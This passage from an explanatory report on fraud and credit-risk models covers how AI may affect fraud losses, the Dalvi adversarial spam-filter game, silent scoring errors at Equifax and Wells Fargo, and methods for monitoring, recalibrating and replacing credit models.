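The loss figures do not yet show how much difference this has made, because they classify fraud by what the victim was told or how the money moved, and a thief's use of AI usually leaves no mark in either. But AI should help most with certain kinds of fraud, and the British figures for those kinds mostly fell in 2025:

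| Type of fraud | How AI could help | Losses in 2024 | Losses in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone banking | Imitated voices | £16.7m | £7.9m |
| Opening card accounts in another person's name | Forged documents | £19.5m | £16.1m |
| Investment scams | Fake adverts and messages | £158.1m | £221.5m |

Losses to thieves posing as bank staff or police were the lowest since at least 2020. UK Finance credits voice-recognition software with helping to protect telephone banking, which fewer people now use. FICO's *UK Demonstrates Resilience in the Face of Relentless Social Engineering Tactics* (2026) points to a fall in identity fraud despite convincing fake identities. That figure may understate the problem, because when a borrower is invented, there is no real person to complain, and the lender may record the unpaid debt as an ordinary default.

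Investment scams fit the warnings better, but the figures do not separate the effect of AI from other causes. The share of authorised scams that began online has fallen every year since 2022, from 78 percent to two-thirds, yet City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims* treats it as a sign of AI use. In a foreword to UK Finance's report, BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin, which sell fraud detection software, cite a 62 percent rise in attempted scams at nine British institutions, but that figure does not distinguish attempts that used AI.

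In French police data, reported cases of fake transfer orders against organisations fell from 680 to 640 in 2025, while losses rose from €36 million to €43 million. OSMP says only that AI could help to sustain this kind of fraud. In Open Banking Limited's *Open Banking Payments and Fraud Monitor* (2026), British payment firms reported that fraud was becoming more sophisticated but not fundamentally different.

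### A game between a filter and a spammer

A bank that retrains its model on recent fraud is always responding to tactics fraudsters have already used. In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues asked whether a model could instead anticipate the next tactic. They described a game between a classifier, which tries to catch bad cases, and an adversary, which disguises them. Fraud was one of the uses they had in mind, but they tested the idea on spam.

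Their classifier gives each email a score by adding up the evidence from its words:

score = sum of ln(how common the word is in spam ÷ how common it is in legitimate email)

Here a high score is suspicious, and the filter blocks emails above a cut-off. The spammer looks for the cheapest set of changes that satisfies

total reduction in score ≥ score − cut-off

and makes them only if they cost less than getting the email through is worth. Suppose an email scores 3 above the cut-off, and adding a harmless word lowers the score by 1.2. Three words are enough. If each costs one unit and getting through is worth 20, the spammer adds them.

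The classifier can do the same calculation. When an innocent-looking email arrives, it finds the spam emails whose easiest disguise would be this one and adds up how common they are. Suppose emails of a certain kind make up 10 in every 1,000 legitimate emails but only 1 in every 1,000 undisguised spam emails. A standard filter lets them through. But if another 200 in every 1,000 spam emails would take this form once disguised, such emails are about 20 times as common in spam as in legitimate email, and the classifier blocks them.

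Dalvi and colleagues tested both filters on a linguistics mailing list with 2,412 legitimate emails and 481 spam emails. The standard filter missed 94 of the spam emails when they were not disguised.

| Spammer's disguise | Missed by the standard filter | Missed by the new filter |
|---|---|---|
| Add up to 20 words | 481 | 93 |
| Add up to 200 characters | 477 | 94 |
| Replace up to 20 words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

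The new filter blocked at most one legitimate email in these tests. When the simulated spammer added words to disguise its emails, the filter did as well as it would have without the disguise. But the filter's designers had also programmed the spammer, so they knew exactly which disguises the filter would face.

When the game continued for many rounds, it never settled. Spammers added certain harmless words until the filter learned to treat them as signs of spam, then dropped them. The filter later stopped treating the words as signs of spam, and the spammers went back to them. Card fraud may have a similar cycle, since its old methods also stay in use.

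### The game's assumptions and the fraud record

The central idea fits the record well, since thieves used copied cards in countries without chips before they tried anything harder. The game can also explain why they would bother to persuade a victim. An authorised scam takes far more effort than using stolen card details, but in the UK it brings in about £2,300 per case, compared with £158 for card fraud. If AI makes persuasion easier, the same rule predicts that more thieves will find it worthwhile.

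Dalvi and colleagues make some assumptions that fit fraud less well, namely that each side knows the other's costs and that the adversary knows the classifier's formula. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, call perfect knowledge unrealistic and study how an attacker could learn enough about a classifier to get past it. But the biggest shifts in card fraud needed little such knowledge, because anyone could find out which countries still used magnetic stripes.

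The game also assumes that nobody has tampered with the initial training data. In practice, missed frauds and blocked payments have already distorted a fraud model's training data. The adversary assumes that the classifier is not designed to handle disguised fraud, which may be true the first time but not after years of competition with banks.

The most serious mismatch is that the spammer can change only features the filter already measures, whereas thieves moved to other countries, other payment methods and finally to deceiving the customers themselves. Even a card model that anticipated every disguise for a stolen card could not have stopped a customer from sending a bank transfer to a fake investment firm. Dalvi and colleagues recognised part of this problem, since they expected people would always need to intervene regularly and wanted to let them add new features.

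### What stable rates leave out

By the official figures, defenders have at least kept pace with fraudsters. Card fraud is a smaller share of spending than it was twenty years ago in Britain and ten years ago in France. OSMP's *Une fraude maîtrisée sur l’ensemble des moyens de paiement* (2025) reports that total French payment fraud was the same in 2024 as in 2019, although the number of transactions rose by 28.7 percent. British banks say they stopped 70 percent of attempted unauthorised fraud by value in 2025, up from about two-thirds in 2018.

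But the official French figures leave out a lot of fraud, because OSMP does not count fake investments, fake online sales or romance scams as payment fraud. In the UK, those three types made up two-thirds of authorised fraud losses in 2025, and all three reached record levels. If French losses followed the same pattern, France's stable total would miss much of the growth. French police record these scams, but a 2023 survey found that only slightly more than one victim in ten files a complaint.

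Changes in rules and definitions also affect the trends. Since 2021, OSMP's main cheque figure has excluded fraud that banks stop after someone deposits the cheque, which lowers the 2025 rate from 0.117 to 0.069 percent. In the UK, banks have had to reimburse most victims of authorised scams since October 2024. The payments regulator, the PSR (2026), reports that victims have recovered 88 percent of the money covered by the rules. Victims now have more reason to report a scam, so part of the rise in 2025 could come from better reporting. The consumer group Which? (2026) points to sharp growth in transfers within the same bank and to other countries, which the rules do not cover.

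Fraud can also fall as a share of spending while the number of victims grows. British remote purchase fraud cost slightly less in 2025 than in 2016, but the number of cases more than doubled, from 1.4 million to 3.2 million. The average loss fell from £300 to £132, partly because extra security checks limit how much a thief can take each time.

Stable national rates are also weak evidence of how long a single fraud model lasts. Since 2022, UK card fraud as a share of spending has changed by no more than 5 percent in any year. But the unchanged model that Sethi and colleagues tested at a large card issuer caught less than half as much fraud, by value, in its sixth month as in its first. National rates reflect the efforts of banks that keep replacing their models and rules, as well as defences that do not depend on a model, such as chips and passcodes.

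## Scoring errors that went unnoticed for weeks or years

A company's own figures can hide a failing model, just as national fraud rates can. In a silent failure, a fault makes a model's outputs wrong without setting off any alarm that its operators watch. Regulators' orders and company filings describe three such errors in some detail, two at the credit bureau Equifax and one at the bank Wells Fargo:

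| Error | Began | First noticed | Corrected | Known effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equifax calculated scores from the wrong date | 17 March 2022 | By 22 March 2022 | 8 April 2022 | Wrong scores or inputs for about 4 million people |
| Equifax duplicated disputed debts | March 2022 | By 12 April 2022 | November 2022 or later | 46,400 credit files |
| Wells Fargo overstated legal fees | March 2010 | 2013 | April 2018 | 870 borrowers wrongly denied help |

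All three are software errors, not drift in a learned model, because the results would have been wrong even if borrowers and the economy had not changed. But some of the reasons the errors went unnoticed also apply to drift.

### A date that stopped moving

Many inputs to a credit score, such as the age of the oldest account, depend on the current date. In March 2022 Equifax changed the code on one of its servers, and some models began calculating such inputs from a fixed date instead, according to the *Consent Order* (2025) from the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator. The CFPB found that Equifax had put "test code" into a live system. The scoring formulas, including FICO's, still worked as designed, but their inputs were wrong.

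The resulting numbers looked ordinary. Suppose the fixed date was three months in the past. An account opened ten years ago would seem to be nine years and nine months old, which might lower the score slightly. A credit application from last week would not count as recent, which might raise it. Many scores would not change, because a scorecard sorts inputs into ranges and a small error usually leaves a borrower in the same range. A check for impossible values would have caught only unusual cases, such as a borrower whose first account was a month old and whose credit history therefore had a negative length.

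National Mortgage Professional's *Equifax Telling Lenders Of Potential Errors In Credit Scores* (2022) breaks down the changes in mortgage scores, using figures that an anonymous industry source said came from Equifax. About 88 percent of scores were unaffected. Fewer than 9 percent changed by up to 10 points, fewer than 3 percent by 11 to 20 points, and fewer than 1 percent by more than 20. Even if all the affected scores had fallen, and the largest changes had averaged 40 points, the average score would have dropped by less than 2 points. The average US household score rose by 7 points in six months of 2020, so a drop that small would have given anyone monitoring the average no reason for alarm.

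Some of the errors probably cancelled out. According to the CFPB's order, more than 600,000 people received scores that were at least 10 points too low, and for 139,000 of them the error was at least 25 points. Equifax said that fewer than 300,000 people's scores shifted by 25 points or more, apparently counting rises as well as falls. If the true number was close to 300,000, about half of these larger errors were rises.

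A 25-point error still matters a great deal to an individual applicant. On the scale used earlier, where 20 points double the odds of repayment, a score 25 points too low makes the odds of default look 2.4 times as high. It also puts an applicant who should have scored 620 at 595, below a cut-off of 600.

Running the old and new code on the same credit files before release should have revealed the fault. If 12 percent of scores differ, a random sample of 50 files has a 99.8 percent chance of including at least one difference. But if the programmer had set the fixed date to the day of the test, both versions would have produced the same scores that day and diverged only later, so a tester also has to repeat the comparison with the system's clock moved forward.

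Equifax later made this kind of comparison by calculating what each score would have been with the corrected code. The *Class Settlement Agreement and Release* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia, 2026) uses the results to define who was affected. The main count of people affected therefore comes from Equifax itself.

### Who found out, and when

The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Assurance of Voluntary Compliance* (2024) says the change produced "unexpected score values" and that Equifax began investigating five days later. The company took another 17 days to correct the error completely, and lenders kept receiving wrong scores in the meantime.

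National Mortgage Professional reported that Equifax first told lenders about the error around 20 May, about nine weeks after it began, and was not then notifying consumers. The trade publication made the story public on 27 May, and the Wall Street Journal reported it on 2 August, according to Insurance Journal (2022). Lawyers who sued Equifax that week said some of the people affected might still not know about the error.

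Borrowers had little chance of finding the error themselves. Equifax has always maintained that the credit reports were correct, and it repeated this in the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Atlanta’s Equifax to pay $100M after miscalculating credit scores* (2026). If so, a borrower who followed the usual advice and checked every entry in their report would have found nothing wrong. Scores also move a little from month to month, so a fall of 15 points would not have seemed strange.

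Mortgage lenders generally use the middle of a borrower's three bureau scores, which partly protected them from the fault but also helped to conceal it. Suppose Equifax gives an applicant 690 and the other bureaus give 680 and 700. If an error lowers Equifax's score by 25 points, the middle score falls by only 10, from 690 to 680. If Equifax's score was already the lowest, the middle score does not change. Lenders that bought only Equifax's score did not have this protection.

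Fannie Mae's *Equifax Coding Error* (2022), a notice to lenders, said that about 12 percent of scores might be wrong and reminded lenders of their duty to correct bad credit data. Three weeks later, Fannie Mae's *Equifax Coding Issue* (2022) told lenders that the errors were not material and that they did not need to reassess the loans. A loan could stand even if the corrected score fell below the required minimum, but Fannie Mae would use the corrected score to price the loan.

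This was a practical way to deal with existing loans, but it did nothing for people who had been denied a loan because of a wrong score. Hudson Valley Press' *AG Letitia James Secures $725,000 From Equifax* reports that Equifax itself offered to reimburse lenders and insurers that gave customers the rates they should have had. This offer didn't help rejected applicants either, because they had no rate to adjust.

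The class settlement is broader because it covers anyone whose wrong score or input Equifax reported to a third party. If all 4 million people claim, the $100 million comes to about $25 each before legal fees. Equifax denies any wrongdoing. The court granted preliminary approval on 17 August 2026, more than four years after the error (Orrick, *Court grants preliminary approval of $100M FCRA class settlement*, 2026). The final approval hearing is scheduled for 22 January 2027 (ConsumerAffairs, 2026).

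### Wrong records in credit files

A coding error can also damage the data that a score relies on, in which case the data must be corrected as well as the code. Equifax's second error in March 2022 created duplicate records of debts that had gone to collectors. The company corrected the code on 12 April but took until at least November to remove the duplicates. Meanwhile, even a sound scoring formula that counts unpaid debts could have counted one debt twice.

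The duplicated debts were ones that consumers had disputed, so many of the people affected had been trying to correct their files. While removing the duplicates, Equifax found another 10,000 that its systems had created since at least January 2020. Some had gone unnoticed for more than two years, and Equifax found them only because it was fixing a newer error. A routine search for debts listed twice in one file could have found them at any time.

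Bad data can also come from a supplier. Equifax relied on an outside company for bankruptcy records, and the CFPB found that it did not meaningfully audit, monitor or test that company's data. As a result, Equifax wrongly deleted some bankruptcies and wrongly kept others, though the CFPB does not say how many. Staff could have checked disputed cases cheaply against the federal courts' public records, but Equifax's policies did not provide for this, even when a consumer had sent documents that contradicted the supplier.

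Disputes should help a credit bureau detect wrong inputs, and Equifax handles about 765,000 of them a month. According to the CFPB, in the vast majority of cases it accepted the response of the company that had supplied the information without reviewing it. It also had no effective way to identify people who repeatedly disputed the same error. A bureau that treats each dispute separately can receive thousands of complaints about one fault without noticing that they share a cause.

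New York's settlement addresses a similar weakness by requiring Equifax to check, at least once a week, the incident reports that business customers file when they find an error. The CFPB also ordered Equifax to review code changes that could affect credit files and to monitor the results after release.

### Legal fees in Wells Fargo's mortgage tool

Wells Fargo used a software tool to decide which struggling borrowers qualified for a loan modification, a change to a mortgage's terms that helps the borrower keep up the payments. For eight years, the tool overstated the attorneys' fees for some borrowers facing foreclosure. According to Fortune's (2018) report on the bank's November 2018 filing, the error led the bank to turn down 870 borrowers who should have qualified, and it eventually foreclosed on about 545 of them.

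A simplified example shows how a wrong fee can change a decision. Suppose a tool adds legal fees to the debt and approves a modification only if the new payment is no more than $1,000 a month. Each $1,000 of debt adds $5.10 to the monthly payment. A borrower who owes $190,000 plus $2,000 in fees would pay about $979 and qualify. If the tool records the fees as $7,000, the payment rises to about $1,005 and the borrower is rejected. Most borrowers are further from the limit and would get the same decision with either fee.

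Over eight years, 870 wrong denials come to about nine a month, which helps explain why they did not stand out. Wells Fargo is the third largest bank in the United States, according to the CFPB's *Wells Fargo Bank, N.A* (2022), and nine extra denials would be hard to see in its monthly totals. To notice the error, a borrower would have needed to know both the fee the tool used and the correct one.

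The outcomes could even make the wrong decisions look right. When a bank refuses to modify a loan and the borrower later loses the home, the records show a borrower who could not afford the mortgage, but not whether the same person would have kept up with lower payments. This is a more severe form of the selective-labels problem, because the refusal itself can cause the outcome that seems to justify it.

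Wells Fargo's 870 wrong refusals to modify mortgages very likely caused some foreclosures, since the purpose of a modification is to prevent foreclosure. The bank said there was no clear "cause and effect" between the error and the foreclosures, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Wells Fargo Quietly Reveals “Calculation Error” That Affected Customers’ Mortgage Loans* (2018). Some of these borrowers would indeed have lost their homes even with a modification. Estimating how many would require comparing them with similar borrowers who received one.

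### Five years after the first warning

Wells Fargo knew about the faulty calculation for most of the time it was in use. NAFCU, a trade association for credit unions, quotes the CFPB's finding that the bank identified the error in 2013 but "concluded that it did not adversely affect borrowers' ability to obtain loan modifications". GlobeSt (2022) adds that the bank tried to correct the error but determined in March 2018 that it had not succeeded.

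In 2013 the bank could have tested its conclusion by rerunning every past refusal with the correct fees. A small random sample might not have been enough. If 1 percent of refusals were wrong, a sample of 100 would have a 37 percent chance of containing none of them. Comparing the fees in the tool with the lawyers' actual bills would have been easier, and would have revealed the fault wherever the fee was too high, including the many cases where the correct fee would not have changed the decision.

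The bank also underestimated the damage when it first disclosed the error. News 9's *Wells Fargo* (2018) reported that, in August 2018, the bank estimated about 625 wrong refusals and about 400 foreclosures, and said it had fixed the tool in late 2015. Three months later, the bank raised both totals by more than a third and said the error had lasted until April 2018.

Wells Fargo initially set aside $8 million to compensate these customers, according to Gibbs Law Group's *Wells Fargo Revises Estimate*. GlobeSt, quoting the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2022), gives a much larger figure of at least $195 million in payments to mortgage borrowers. Other problems may account for most of the gap, because the larger sum also covers miscalculated fees and other charges for thousands of borrowers.

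### A fault that customers could see

The people harmed by an error sometimes notice it. According to a CFPB press release, Wells Fargo froze more than 1 million accounts because "a faulty automated filter" had flagged a possible fraudulent deposit. Customers could not use any of the money in their accounts for an average of at least two weeks. They must have noticed quickly, but the number of frozen accounts suggests that their complaints did not stop the freezes quickly.

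One possible reason these errors went unnoticed is that even a good fraud model can produce mostly false alarms, as in the card example near the start. Honest customers will complain even when the model is working well, so complaints alone are not evidence of a fault. To detect one, a bank would have to track the share of its freezes that turned out to involve fraud and notice when that share fell.

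The bank's response to the filter's alerts was also part of the problem. The CFPB says the bank froze accounts even when it had options that would not have harmed customers. A filter with the same error rate would have done far less damage if the bank had phoned customers after an alert. The CFPB does not attribute the fault to drift, so the case is better evidence about how a bank acts on alerts than about how models degrade over time.

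### Failures with no correct score to compare

The Equifax and Wells Fargo scoring errors came from wrong code and wrong inputs. A model can also fail unnoticed because a company uses it on people it was not built for, or because it gets worse before the outcomes that would reveal the decline are known. The clearest examples of both come from researchers' tests rather than enforcement orders. Rajan and colleagues' subprime model failed on borrowers whom lenders had screened less carefully. Sethi and colleagues left their fraud model unchanged, and late labels would have hidden its decline.

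Coding errors are easier to prove afterwards than model drift. Equifax could rerun its corrected software and find the score that each person should have had on a given day. That gave regulators a start date, an end date and a list of the people affected. An outdated model has no corrected version to rerun. The lender can build a new model and compare the two, but good models often give the same person different scores, as Classic FICO and VantageScore do, and neither score is simply wrong.

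The Fair Credit Reporting Act, the law that Equifax faced, is also easier to apply to factual errors than to poor predictions. It requires bureaus to follow reasonable procedures to ensure "maximum possible accuracy" in the information they report about a person. A regulator can show that a file lists the same debt twice, but would find it harder to show that a formula fitted in 2005 gave one borrower an unfair score in 2025.

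Comparing old and new code would have caught Equifax's fixed date, but it can't detect drift. When the economy or the borrowers change, the software stays the same and gives the same file the same score as before. A lender then depends on monitoring statistics and on outcomes that may take months or years to arrive.

### Why known cases cannot give a failure rate

The documented cases show how scoring errors can stay hidden, but not how common such errors are. Calculating a failure rate would require knowing how many scoring systems are in use and how many have failed, including failures nobody has found, and neither number is available. Undiscovered errors are a real concern because Equifax might never have found its older duplicate debts without the newer error.

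The record also understates how long errors last, because it omits those nobody has found yet. Suppose companies introduced one error a year from 2010 to 2026, and each took ten years to find. By the end of 2026 the record would contain seven of the 17, and none introduced after 2016. If each had taken a month to find, nearly all 17 would be on record. The recent errors on record are therefore mostly ones that somebody caught quickly. Equifax took five days to notice its 2022 date error, which could be typical, or other errors from that year could take longer to find and still be undetected. The same bias affects the incident reports that AI companies publish.

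Errors in a borrower's favour are especially likely to go unrecorded. New York and Pennsylvania counted the residents whose scores Equifax had wrongly lowered, about 77,000 in New York and 51,000 in Pennsylvania, because they were the ones harmed. Someone whose score was 25 points too high had no reason to complain. If that person later defaulted, the lender would probably have treated the default as one of the losses it expects at any score.

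## Monitoring, retraining and replacing models in use

Defaults can take two years to reveal an outdated model, so in the meantime most lenders watch the scores themselves, usually with the population stability index, or PSI. They sort scores into bands and compare the share of applicants in each band today (actual) with the share when they built the model (expected):

PSI = sum over bands of (actual − expected) × ln(actual ÷ expected)

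| Score band | Expected | Actual | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 40% | −0.10 × ln 0.80 = 0.022 |
| Middle | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| High | 20% | 30% | 0.10 × ln 1.50 = 0.041 |
| PSI | | | 0.063 |

The two factors in each term always have the same sign, so a fall in one band cannot cancel a rise in another.

The formula for the population stability index (PSI) does not include outcomes. Suppose a recession doubles the default rates in three score bands, from 8, 4 and 1 percent to 16, 8 and 2 percent, but the applicants' scores stay the same. Each band's actual share of applicants still equals its expected share, so PSI is zero.

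The population stability index (PSI) did not rise with defaults before the 2008 crash. Sousa, Gama and Brandão (2015), in *The roles of short-term and long-term memory in credit scoring*, calculated the year-to-year PSI of borrowers' credit scores in the database of the mortgage agency Freddie Mac. It was 0.00 in 2007, although the share of loans that defaulted within a year rose from 0.41 percent for 2006 loans to 1.02 percent for 2007 loans. PSI reached 0.28 only in 2009, when lending had already become safer because lenders had turned to borrowers with the highest scores. By 2010 it was back to 0.00, because the cautious lending of 2009 had become the baseline.

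### The origin of 0.10 and 0.25

By custom, a population stability index below 0.10 requires no action, a value between 0.10 and 0.25 calls for an investigation, and anything higher may mean rebuilding the model. Potgieter, van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, trace these thresholds to an example that Lewis published in 1994. Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, points out that people use them without considering how often they raise false alarms or miss real changes.

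Both kinds of error depend on the number of borrowers. If nothing has changed, chance alone produces an average PSI of roughly

(number of bands − 1) ÷ number of borrowers

With ten bands and 90 borrowers, that is already 0.10. Potgieter and colleagues note that several South African banks have portfolios of fewer than 100 borrowers. But in a portfolio of a million, the shift in the table above would move 100,000 people out of the lowest band, and the customary rule would require no action.

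One proposed measure of population change squares the change in each band's share of borrowers, divides it by the expected share and adds up the results. The bank decides how large a change in any band's share it can accept, then calculates the threshold from that tolerance, the number of bands and the number of borrowers. This is a sounder test of whether the population has changed, but it cannot detect a change in default risk.

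### A high PSI at Lending Club

PSI can also be high when a model is still sound, since covariate shift moves the shares but need not make the predictions wrong.

Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, trained a logistic regression on Lending Club's 2008 loans and left it unchanged for ten years:

| Loans made in | Score PSI | Default rate |
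|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 0.014 | 13% |
| 2011 | 0.243 | 15% |
| 2013 | 1.029 | 16% |
| 2015 | 0.615 | 20% |
| 2016 | 0.697 | 24% |
| 2018 | 0.759 | 25% |

By the customary PSI rule, the model was due for a rebuild every year from 2012. But PSI did not track the default rate well. It peaked in 2013, when the default rate was only 3 percentage points above its 2009 level, and was lower in 2016, when the default rate was 8 points higher than in 2013. Lending Club had also grown from 4,716 loans in the 2009 data to 376,905 in the 2015 data, so a change in its borrowers was to be expected.

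Solozobov does not report how well the 2008 model ranked these loans. Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues tested newer models trained on the same lender's data in *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026). Their logistic regression, trained on 2013 loans, had an AUC of 0.637 on other 2013 loans and 0.653 on loans from 2016. The two other kinds of model they tried also ranked the later loans slightly better. These results show that ranking power can hold up in years when PSI triggers an alarm, though they do not prove that the 2008 model still worked.

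Solozobov proposes combining four measures that need no outcomes: the PSI of the scores, the PSI of the inputs and two measures of how confident the model's predictions are. All four were above their limits from 2012 to 2018, which gives a lender little help in deciding when to act. When he reversed the recorded outcomes of up to a quarter of the loans, none of the measures changed, because none of them uses outcomes. He concludes that lenders also need regular checks on cases with known outcomes, or a second model to compare with the first.

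Forrest and Djurovic, whose constructed example had a huge but harmless PSI, suggest weighting each change in the population by how far it would move the scorecard's weights in a refit. In their example, one extra borrower in the most sensitive group counts about 120 times as much as one in the largest group of risky borrowers. This weighting should reduce false alarms, but it misses any change in risk that occurs without a change in the population.

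### Checking predictions against outcomes

The direct way to check a model's calibration is to compare predicted defaults with actual ones, which bank supervisors call outcomes analysis. If a model predicts a default rate of 3.2 percent for 1,000 loans, the lender should expect 32 defaults, and chance would rarely push the number above 43. If 50 borrowers default, the calibration is almost certainly off. But with a 24-month outcome window, a lender that makes 1,000 such loans a month will have made another 24,000 with the same model before it has this result.

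A lender can get an earlier signal by tracking milder problems than default, such as how many borrowers fall 30 days behind within three months. Some of these borrowers will recover, so the lender has to know how often early lateness leads to default, and that rate can drift too.

Outcomes can also show that a model's ranking power has fallen, but not why. In *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration*, Wang (2026), a model validator at Citigroup, proposes ruling out the possible causes in a fixed order. Wang measures ranking power by the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic.

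1. Chance. The bank redraws its old and new samples many times to see how much the fall in KS varies. It goes on only if the whole 95 percent range lies beyond its limit, for instance a fall of 20 percent.
2. Business mix. It sets aside products that exist in only one period and reweights the old loans to match today's mix of the rest.
3. Covariate shift. It reweights the old loans again so that borrowers' inputs match today's.
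4. Model decay. Any large fall that remains counts against the model.

In one of Wang's simulations, the shares of two products changed from 70 and 30 percent to 30 and 70 percent, and KS fell from 59.8 to 45.8 percent. Reweighting explained almost all of the fall. In another simulation, KS fell from 74.6 to 27.3 percent and reweighting explained none of the fall, which correctly indicated a problem with the model.

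The method has not yet been tested on a real portfolio. Its third step relies on a classifier to distinguish old borrowers from new ones. In the model-decay simulation, the two groups were identical by design, so the classifier's AUC should have been about 0.5, but it was 0.644. The classifier had probably learned from noise, which could distort the weights on real loans.

A model may need replacing even when its performance fell because the borrowers changed, not because the model was faulty. In a third simulation, a high-risk group grew from 35 to 75 percent of borrowers, and KS fell from 51.3 to 21.5 percent. The diagnosis was covariate shift, but the lender would still have a model that barely separates good from bad risks among its current applicants. A model built for the high-risk group might do better.

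### Resetting the calibration

If the model still ranks borrowers correctly by risk and only the overall default rate has changed, the simplest fix is to add the same constant to every borrower's log-odds.

Shoeibi and colleagues tested models trained on 2013 loans, of which 15.6 percent defaulted, on 2016 loans, of which 23.3 percent defaulted. The models predicted too few defaults, missing the actual rate by an average of 7 to 8 percentage points across ten bands of predicted risk. Correcting the predictions with a single constant reduced that error by 64 to 93 percent. The correction is about 14 points on the scale used earlier.

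They also trained new models on 2016 loans to see what retraining could have added. The new models' AUC was only 0.8 to 1.6 points higher on a 100-point scale. Under their rules, the right response to this pattern is recalibration. Retraining is better if the predictions are still poor after recalibration and a model trained on new loans is at least 5 AUC points ahead.

No lender could have made this exact correction in time, because the constant came from the actual default rate of the 2016 loans. A lender has to forecast that rate or use the rate from older loans, and the 2006 mortgages described earlier would have been a poor guide to 2007. The test could also have missed subtler drift. When Shoeibi and colleagues added artificial changes to the data, only the largest, which altered 9.2 percent of the outcomes, stood out clearly, and only with random forests. Part of the rise in defaults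 may also come from leaving out loans that were still open. A loan can default long before it would have been repaid, so the omission may inflate the default rate for later years. The later rates in Solozobov's table may be inflated for the same reason.

How much history to use depends on what the prediction is for. Sousa and colleagues note that international capital rules require banks to calibrate on at least five years of data. A long-run average suits setting capital, which has to last through a recession, but a lender setting interest rates for next year's loans may need a more current estimate.

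### Short and long memories

When the ranking itself has worsened, the lender has to refit the weights and decide how many old loans to keep.

Sousa and colleagues compared three scorecards using 16.7 million fixed-rate mortgages made between 1999 and early 2013. They built the first from 1999 loans and never changed it. They rebuilt the second every year from only the latest year's loans (the short memory), and the third every year from all loans since 1999 (the long memory). They compared the scorecards' Gini coefficients, which measure how well a scorecard ranks loans by risk, on loans made one year after each rebuild.

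The unchanged scorecard gradually fell behind, and the gap was widest after 2007. The model with a short memory consistently beat the one with a long memory, even in calm years, when the researchers had expected the opposite. Yet in the abstract of the journal version, *Dynamic credit score modeling with short-term and long-term memories*, they write that a long memory is favoured outside shocks, a claim the 2015 results do not support.

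The test design makes both rebuilt scorecards look better than they would in use. A model trained on one year's loans scored the next year's, but the lender would not have known whether the first year's borrowers had defaulted until the end of that next year. Sousa and colleagues acknowledge this and say they wanted to keep the results for 2000. In practice the wait is longer because, by their account, building and launching a scorecard takes 9 to 18 months.

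Other results are less favourable to retraining. Sousa and colleagues report that a logistic regression Pavlidis and co-authors designed to keep adapting to new loans did no better, on the UK bank loans Hand had used, than a model built on 1993 data and never updated. In a 2013 forecasting contest that Sousa's team won, their best model used the longest history available. Adapting probably helped more with the Freddie Mac loans because they spanned a housing crash.

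The short memory's success need not conflict with Kiefer and Mayock's finding that training on good and bad years together prevented the most extreme errors. Kiefer and Mayock measured calibration, while Sousa and colleagues measured ranking. Last year's loans can be the best data for ranking borrowers by risk, yet be little help in predicting how many will default in a recession. A lender could use recent loans to set the model's weights and a longer history to set the overall default rate.

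### Running a challenger

A lender unsure about an update can keep its current model, the champion, and test another, the challenger, beside it. Amed, Chan and Banerjee (2025), in *PDx*, turned this into a routine. Each month, or each quarter for business loans, they retrained four kinds of model, once on all loans since the start and once on a moving window of recent loans. They tested the new models and the champion on recent loans with known outcomes, then used the best one to score the next period's applicants. They left a gap between the test loans and the new applicants because loan outcomes take time to become known.

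Their AUC results after twelve periods were:

| Loans | Original model, first period | Original model, twelfth period | Current champion, twelfth period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 0.697 | 0.679 | 0.701 |
| US small businesses | 0.938 | 0.889 | 0.948 |
| Indian two-wheelers | 0.657 | 0.599 | 0.628 |

One of their tables gives the last figure as 0.725, but 0.628 matches the gain they report. On the two-wheeler loans, regular updating recovered only about half of the lost AUC. On the Lending Club loans, the 30 percent of borrowers the model ranked riskiest included 55.4 percent of defaulters with updating and 53.2 percent without.

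The moving window did better on the small-business loans from the third quarter onwards, but on the other two data sets each window did better at times.

Retraining sometimes made models worse. In the third month on Lending Club loans, the original neural network had an AUC of 0.645, while the two retrained versions had AUCs of 0.629 and 0.616. The challenger routine can catch such failures. In the last quarter on small-business loans, it kept the previous quarter's champion, with an AUC of 0.948, over a newly retrained model with an AUC of 0.905. A lender that automatically installed its latest model would have lost more than 4 AUC points.

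These tests used only loans that a lender had approved, which hides part of the difference between two models. Suppose that, out of 1,000 applicants, both models would accept the same 500, and each would also accept 100 whom the other would reject. If the challenger only produces scores in the background, the lender doesn't learn whether the 100 people whom only the challenger would accept would repay. To find out, it has to let the challenger decide some applications, such as a random tenth. It would then lend to about ten of those 100 people and see whether they repay.

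### The costs of changing a model

Frequent retraining can make a model follow noise. Suppose a group of borrowers has a constant default rate of 5 percent and the lender makes 200 loans to it each year. Chance will often move the observed rate to 3.5 percent in one year and 6.5 percent in another. A model retrained each year on only that year's loans would change these borrowers' scores by about 19 points between those two years.

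Choosing among many challengers adds to the problem. Amed and colleagues replaced the champion whenever a challenger beat it on the test loans, by any margin. In some months the best two candidates were only 0.1 AUC points apart, so some replacements were probably due to luck. A lender could require a challenger to win by more than chance would explain. Wang sets a similar requirement for a fall in KS before investigating it.

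Retraining a model only on recent loans can also erase patterns it learned from the last recession, much as the fraud models described earlier became worse at detecting older fraud. Each release also adds a risk of introducing a coding error like the one at Equifax.

Full replacement makes sense when new data or a different method is likely to rank borrowers much better, or when a new product has attracted borrowers unlike those in the old model's training data. But the new scores are not comparable with the old ones, so the lender has to reset its cut-offs, prices and PSI baseline. It can scale the new score so that 620 corresponds to the same odds as before, but many borrowers' scores will still change. A customer refused at 610 under the old model might score 630 under the new one without having changed anything, and a chart of average scores over ten years will combine real changes in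 borrowers with changes of model.

### US guidance from 2011 to 2026

For fifteen years, the main US text on managing these risks was the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually called SR 11-7. The OCC (2011), which supervises national banks, wrote in its bulletin on the guidance that sound validation has three parts: assessing whether the model's design makes sense, monitoring the model in use, and comparing its predictions with outcomes.

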